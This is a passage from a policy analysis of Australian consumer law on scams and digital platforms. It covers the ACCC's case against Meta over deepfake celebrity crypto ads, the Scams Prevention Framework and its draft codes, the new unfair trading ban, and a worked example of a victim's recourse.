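A platform is liable under the ACL for its own misleading conduct, but not automatically for what its users and advertisers say. In 2013 the High Court ruled that Google had not broken the law by displaying advertisers' misleading search ads, because ordinary users would have understood the claims as the advertisers' own. Publishers of advertising also have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that an ad would break the law. A platform is more likely to be liable if it adopts an advertiser's claim as its own. It can also be liable as an accessory to a breach, but normally only if it knew the essential facts.

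The ACCC has used both arguments against Meta in a case it started in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The case concerns Facebook ads that the court documents call "Celeb-Bait", according to Sprintlaw. People who clicked on the ads reached pages that falsely showed well-known Australians endorsing a cryptocurrency trading product.

The ACCC's main allegation is that Meta itself engaged in misleading conduct by publishing the ads, according to ICPEN's *ACCC takes action over alleged misleading conduct by Meta*. In Blockworks' *Australian Regulator Sues Meta Over ‘Scam’ Crypto Ads*, Rod Sims, then the ACCC's chair, stressed that Meta's business depends on helping advertisers reach the users most likely to click. This is probably the ACCC's best answer to the Google ruling, since it portrays Meta as doing more than passing on other people's messages. But Google also selected which ads to show,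 so that argument may not be enough.

According to the legal blog Bits of Blocks, the ACCC's accessory argument is that Meta knew scam ads were appearing, that more would follow, and that its review processes did not stop them. The ACCC asks the court to attribute knowledge to the company through its systems, without claiming that any individual at Meta knew the content of each ad when it went up. It accepts that this argument is somewhat novel.

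Meta has tried to get parts of the claim struck out. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia considered objections to the accessory claim and an attempt to limit the case to specifically identified ads. The court required the regulators to amend their claim, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Federal Court orders amendment of claim in a consumer law case*. On 5 September 2025 the Federal Court of Australia (2025) dismissed a further application by Meta, ordered it to pay costs and let the regulators file their amended claim. By then, more than three years after the ACCC sued, the parties were still arguing about how it should put its case. There appears to have been no judgment on liability since.

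The outcome matters for AI because platforms rely on automated systems to review ads. If the ACCC wins on attribution, a platform could be liable for scam ads that its systems had enough information to flag, even if no employee had looked at them. If it loses, a platform that automates its checks may find it easier to deny knowing about the scams. Treasury saw no evidence that the existing rules for attributing knowledge to companies were unsuitable for AI, but the Meta case suggests they are far from settled.

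### Shopping agents

The ACCC has since become more concerned about AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as buying goods with little prompting. In a January 2026 interview, *AI Bots Could Collude to Fix Prices and Harm Consumers*, Cass-Gottlieb called them a key concern for the year. The article warns that sellers could trick an agent into accepting a more expensive deal. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), published in November, reports that AI tools were accidentally steering shoppers to fake stores that scammers had built with AI.

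If an agent repeats a ghost store's false claims to its user, the ordinary rules apply. The law is less clear when the agent buys without asking, because the customer may never have seen the claims. A court would have to decide whether deceiving the software amounts to misleading the person who uses it. The agent's provider might also be liable, for example if it had promised to check that sellers were genuine. A case against the store or the provider would need a record of what the agent saw and did, and the ACCC has warned that AI applications may not automatically keep this information in a form people can use as evidence.

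## What became of the proposals by late 2026

The government responded to the ACCC's fifth report on 8 December 2023. It supported the recommendations in principle but dealt with them separately. It included scams in its plan for mandatory industry codes, on which Treasury had begun consulting the week before, and left the unfair trading ban with the consumer ministers. It asked the industry to write voluntary standards for complaints about platforms by July 2024 and put off a decision on the ombuds scheme. No comparable measure followed for fake reviews.

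Three years later, Parliament has passed laws on scams and unfair trading, but the main duties in both start in 2027. This is where each proposal stood in early December 2026:

| ACCC proposal of 2022 | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Notice-and-action for scams | In the Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025; duties start on 31 March 2027 |
| Notice-and-action for fake reviews and harmful apps | No general duty |
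| Verification of business users | In a draft code |
| Licence checks on financial advertisers | In a draft code |
| Disclosure of how platforms check reviews | No duty |
| Public reporting on scams, apps and reviews | No general duty; platforms will report scam information to the regulator |
| Internal dispute resolution standards | Scam complaints only, from 31 March 2027 |
| Ombuds scheme | Scam complaints only, from 31 March 2027 |
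| Ban on unfair trading practices | Passed on 2 July 2026; starts on 1 July 2027 |

### How the Scams Prevention Framework works

Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. Once a minister designates an industry under the Act, companies in that industry must follow six principles, which cover governance, prevention, detection, reporting, disruption and response. The minister can add a code of more specific duties for each industry, and rules on matters such as which companies are exempt. The first three industries are banking, telecommunications and digital platforms. According to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* page, the ACCC oversees the whole scheme and enforces the platforms' duties, while ASIC supervises banks and the communications regulator supervises telecommunications companies.

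The Act defines a scam, broadly, as an attempt to engage a consumer that involves deception and would cause loss or harm if it succeeded, for instance by getting the person's money or personal information. The definition applies whether or not the scammer used AI. A thief who hacks into an account without tricking anyone probably falls outside it.

The definition of a scam was contested while the bill was before Parliament. Parliament of Australia's *Operation of the Scams Prevention Framework* records that an industry association asked for a list of exclusions, including Ponzi schemes and misleading conduct, while the Law Council wanted the definition to capture phishing and remote access scams more fully. The definition affects how ghost stores are treated. A store that takes the money and sends nothing looks like a scam, but one that sends a badly made dress may count only as an ordinary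 consumer dispute.

Many of the duties begin when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, which the Act calls having "actionable scam intelligence". The company must take reasonable steps over the next 28 days to find out whether it is one. Meanwhile, it must take proportionate steps to disrupt the activity. If it blocks something that turns out to be legitimate, the Act protects it from being sued as long as it promptly reverses the block where it can.

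The law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts the penalties at up to A$50 million per contravention. Victims can complain to the company, take an unresolved complaint to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), or sue for damages. But there is no presumption that victims get their money back, as Information Age reported when the bill passed. They will need to show that a company failed in its duties, except perhaps for small losses.

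### What is in force

The government designated parts of the three industries on 28 May 2026, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026). The instrument designates kinds of service and does not name companies. The government had said it would start with social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. That list leaves out app stores and online retail marketplaces, which the ACCC had wanted to cover.

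The first rules are also in force. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026), dated 31 August, mainly contain exceptions and tests based on revenue and Australian user numbers that help to decide which companies are covered. Companies providing designated services had to join AFCA by 1 September 2026. Most other duties start on 31 March 2027, and ASIC expects more to follow by the end of 2027.

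The industry codes still appear to be only drafts. Treasury published them in May 2026 as the *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—SPF Codes) Instrument 2026*, and they cannot start before 31 March 2027. The draft has a placeholder for the telecommunications provisions and does not yet specify how a platform must verify someone's identity, which will largely determine how hard the check is to get around.

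### How the duties compare with the ACCC's

On scams, the draft platform code follows the ACCC's notice-and-action proposal closely and in places goes further. Platforms would need a free way to report scams at any hour, with help from a person available, and would have to acknowledge each report within 24 hours. They would have to suspend a suspected scam ad while they investigated. If it proved to be a scam, they would have to remove it, block similar ads and disable the accounts behind it. They would also have to take reasonable steps to warn people who may have been affected. DIGI had objected in 2023 that a platform may not know who saw an ad, and the words "reasonable steps" give platforms some leeway if so.

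The draft is weaker on explanations. The ACCC wanted platforms to explain why they had left a reported item up. The draft would let people follow the progress of their report, but would not require the platform to give them reasons.

Verification would be broader than the ACCC proposed. Platforms would have to take reasonable steps to verify every new user, whereas the ACCC had asked for checks only on business users. Before showing an ad, platforms would also have to confirm that the advertiser had never been banned and held any Australian licence the product required, and that the person placing the ad was authorised to act for the advertiser. The ACCC had proposed licence checks only for financial products. The new identity check would largely not apply to existing ordinary accounts, so a scammer might buy or hijack one.

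The largest difference is in which platforms are covered. The ACCC wanted the duties it proposed to apply to every relevant platform regardless of size, but the Treasury (2026) consultation guide explains that user and revenue tests will limit which platforms the framework covers. Exempting small platforms saves them money, but scammers could move to them.

### A deepfake advertisement, step by step

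Suppose that in December 2026 a woman on a large social media platform sees an ad in which a deepfake of a well-known economist recommends a share-trading service. She clicks the ad and joins a messaging group, where a scammer poses as the economist's assistant. She then transfers A$20,000 to an account at another bank. The start of this example follows a pattern ASIC (2026) describes in a warning about fake endorsements.

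The platform has no duty under the framework yet, so it does not have to check the advertiser or act on a report by any deadline. Whether it could be liable under the ACL is unsettled while the ACCC's case against Meta continues.

Her bank can warn her or hold the payment, and many banks already do, but the framework does not yet require this. The ePayments Code doesn't help her much because it protects customers when someone else makes a payment from their account, and she authorised this one herself.

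She should call her bank immediately, because it may still be able to recall the money, and report the ad to the platform and Scamwatch. If the bank will not compensate her, she can go to AFCA. HWL Ebsworth's *AFCA’s New Rules and the Scams Prevention Framework* explains that since 12 March 2026 AFCA has also been able to examine the bank that received the money. This helps because that bank may have missed signs that a criminal was using the account. But AFCA can't hear a complaint against the platform under the Scams Prevention Framework until 31 March 2027, according to *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026).

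If the same thing happened after that date, and the government had adopted the draft codes unchanged, the platform would have to check the advertiser and the ad before showing it. This might stop the scam at the start, but the scammers could get past the checks by disguising the ad as news and showing reviewers a harmless page. ASIC warns that scammers quote other firms' licence numbers or impersonate licensed businesses, so a platform would also need to confirm that the advertiser was the licence holder.

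Before she paid, the bank would tell her whether the account name matched the account number. If it didn't, the bank would have to warn her of a possible scam and let her stop. A careful scammer would give her the real name on the account, so a match would prove little. The bank would also have to monitor for unusual payments, warn her about types of transaction it had identified as high-risk, and check whether any such payment was part of a scam before it went through.

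Once her bank reasonably believed the payment was a scam, it would have to ask the receiving bank to help reverse it. The receiving bank would have to take reasonable steps to do so and to close, freeze or restrict the account. If the scammer had already converted the money into cryptocurrency, the receiving bank might have nothing left to return.

She could then complain to both banks and the platform. If a company had not resolved her complaint within 30 days, it would have to tell her why and how to reach AFCA. The companies would also need systems for deciding how to divide any liability between them. The lawyers Galvin and Kiley doubt that this will be simple, since victims are likely to ask only their bank for compensation and may not help it identify the platform. The draft would require a company to tell her that others might be involved, but only where relevant.

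The government has also proposed that companies automatically repay losses under A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Her A$20,000 loss is well above that. The Act will eventually entitle complainants to a statement about the company's compliance, which would help her because she can't see what the platform knew about the ad. Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2026) indicates that this duty still depends on further rules.

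### Stephen Koukoulas and Meta

Scammers harm the people they impersonate as well as the people they rob. In *Meta makes $$$ from deepfake AI scams… then fails to assist victims* (2026), the economist Stephen Koukoulas describes finding a deepfake video of himself promoting a share-trading scheme. Strangers wrote to ask whether the scheme was real, and some who had lost money asked him how to get it back. He contacted Scamwatch, which advised him to keep warning people publicly. ASIC later told him that Meta would not delete the fakes or use its account information to help trace the people behind them.

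Other evidence supports much of this. ASIC (2026) lists Koukoulas as the fourth most impersonated public figure in online scams in the year to June 2026, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the markets analyst Tom Piotrowski and the finance journalist Alan Kohler. Capital Brief's *Scammers are making AI deepfakes of 'the Kouk' and other economists* reports that its journalists saw an unauthorised Instagram video in which he seemed to endorse an investment scheme.

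The claim about Meta's refusal is less certain. Koukoulas heard it from ASIC, and his publisher, Independent Australia, was already in a dispute with Meta over other fake posts. The Instagram video that Capital Brief saw has since come down, although it isn't clear who removed it. Meta does not appear to have answered his account publicly. It says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, along with 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Those figures don't show how many scam ads it missed or how it treats people who report being impersonated.

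Koukoulas wants a law that would make platforms remove such posts after a report and reveal who was behind them. The draft code would largely meet the first demand. If Meta had reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, it would have to limit the spread of the video while it investigated, and remove it if the suspicion proved right. But the draft would not make Meta tell him who had made the fake. Much of the fraud he describes took place on WhatsApp, and the draft would not require messaging services to decrypt messages, so they would depend heavily on users' reports.

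### Scam losses and the part played by AI

Australians lost A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, including A$837.7 million to investment scams, according to National Anti-Scam Centre figures in The New Daily's *Hijacked economist’s impersonation scams warning* (2026). Losses rose about 7% from 2024, after two years of decline, but were still well below the A$3.1 billion lost in 2022.

Like the figures for earlier years, these can't isolate the part played by AI.

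ASIC's figures come a little closer to measuring AI-enabled losses. In the year to June 2026, Scamwatch received reports of A$7.4 million in losses from scams that used the ten most common impersonations. Some of those scams may have used an ordinary photograph, and the figure omits unreported losses and scams that used AI in other ways. It could therefore be higher or lower than the true total.

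ASIC also removed more than 19,400 online scams that year, up from 6,915 the year before. It says AI is making investment scams more convincing, but removals rose partly because ASIC put more effort into them.

The framework may not fix this gap. The draft codes would require companies to record the type of scam, how the scammer made contact, and identifiers such as web addresses and social media profiles, but not whether the scam seemed to involve AI. Recording that too would take little extra work, though the answers would often be guesses.

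### The ban on unfair trading practices

The unfair trading ban took longer to reach Parliament than the scam law. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 58, 2025-26* traces the ban from an agreement between consumer ministers in September 2022 through consultations in August 2023 and November 2024. Parliament passed the bill without amendment on 2 July 2026, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026). The ban will take effect eight years after the ACCC first recommended it.

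The new law has three main parts, as HWL Ebsworth sets out: a general ban in section 28B of the ACL, a rule on drip pricing in section 48A, and rules for subscriptions in sections 48B to 48H. According to Bright Law's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament*, the general ban covers conduct that manipulates a consumer and causes, or is likely to cause, detriment, which need not be financial. The ACL's maximum penalties apply.

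This addresses the main weakness of existing law. A shop that times genuine offers for moments when a customer is impulsive could now be at risk. The ACCC would still have to show that the timing was manipulation rather than ordinary marketing, and that the customer was likely to be worse off. If an AI system treats each customer differently, the ACCC would probably need the company's records to show this.

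The subscription rules should be easier to enforce, since an investigator can sign up and try to cancel. They also protect small businesses, while the general ban protects only individual consumers.

### Fake reviews and other complaints

Parliament has not enacted the ACCC's proposals on fake reviews. The scam codes might indirectly lead to the removal of some fake reviews, because a platform would have to remove content relating to a scam, and ASIC says scammers use fake reviews to make bogus investments look genuine. But a review site would have no new duty to explain how it checks reviews or to look for ordinary fakes, such as those a restaurant writes about itself with a chatbot.

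The platforms do not appear to have published voluntary industry-wide standards for handling complaints in general, by that deadline or since. DIGI did launch a voluntary code on scams in July 2024. When the government released the draft scam codes, Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino said in a statement that it was "moving beyond voluntary action". The government has done so for scams, but users whose accounts are wrongly suspended still depend largely on the platform's own process.

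AFCA will give scam victims much of what the ACCC proposed for an ombuds scheme, including decisions that bind the company if the victim accepts them. Using one body for three industries also meets DIGI's request for a scheme that could handle complaints about several companies at once. AFCA is already busy, having received 119,949 complaints in 2025–26, including 6,706 about scams. No equivalent body hears complaints about suspended accounts, fake reviews or harmful apps that fall outside the definition of a scam.

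A newer law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, may improve complaint handling. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026, and it requires online services, including AI chatbots, to protect Australians from seriously harmful material and conduct. *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (McGuirk, 2026) reports a maximum penalty of 5% of a company's global revenue. The model described in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* includes an internal dispute resolution process and powers to order the removal of "nudification" apps. But the government aimed the law at harms such as child exploitation and pro-terror material, according to Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care*, so it seems unlikely to help much with a fake review or a disputed charge.

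### Arguments over further duties

Consumer groups think the scam duties are too weak. *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), which Consumer Action Law Centre drafted with CHOICE and ACCAN on behalf of twelve organisations, called the May 2026 package "weak and confusing". The case for going further is strongest on compensation, because victims see only their side of the scam and the companies hold the records that would show what went wrong. Britain already requires banks to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a payment, up to a limit, so Australia's A$3,000 proposal is modest by comparison.

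Banks support duties on all three industries, as the Australian Banking Association's *Banks welcome draft scams codes progress* (2025) shows. They have an interest in sharing the cost with platforms, but their position is also reasonable, because by the time a bank sees the payment, the customer may have spent weeks being persuaded by material that a platform carried.

Businesses outside the first three industries covered by the framework are wary of being added. DECA (2026), which represents digital asset companies, opposes extending the framework to its members without separate consultation and a cost-benefit analysis. It also fears that banks and platforms, in their efforts to comply, will treat honest crypto businesses unfairly. This is a real risk because companies face large penalties for missing a scam but have legal protection when they block an honest business by mistake. The draft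 codes require companies to reverse wrongful blocks, but a small retailer whose ads disappeared for the four weeks before Christmas could not recover the lost sales.

Opponents of the Digital Duty of Care Act raise a different objection, that vague duties with heavy penalties will lead platforms to censor lawful speech. The US ambassador, David Brat, made this argument the day before the Act passed, and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the Act if he wins the 2028 election. The objection is weaker against scam rules, since few people would defend a right to run a fraudulent ad. It would matter more for rules on fake reviews, because a platform under pressure might delete honest criticism of a business.
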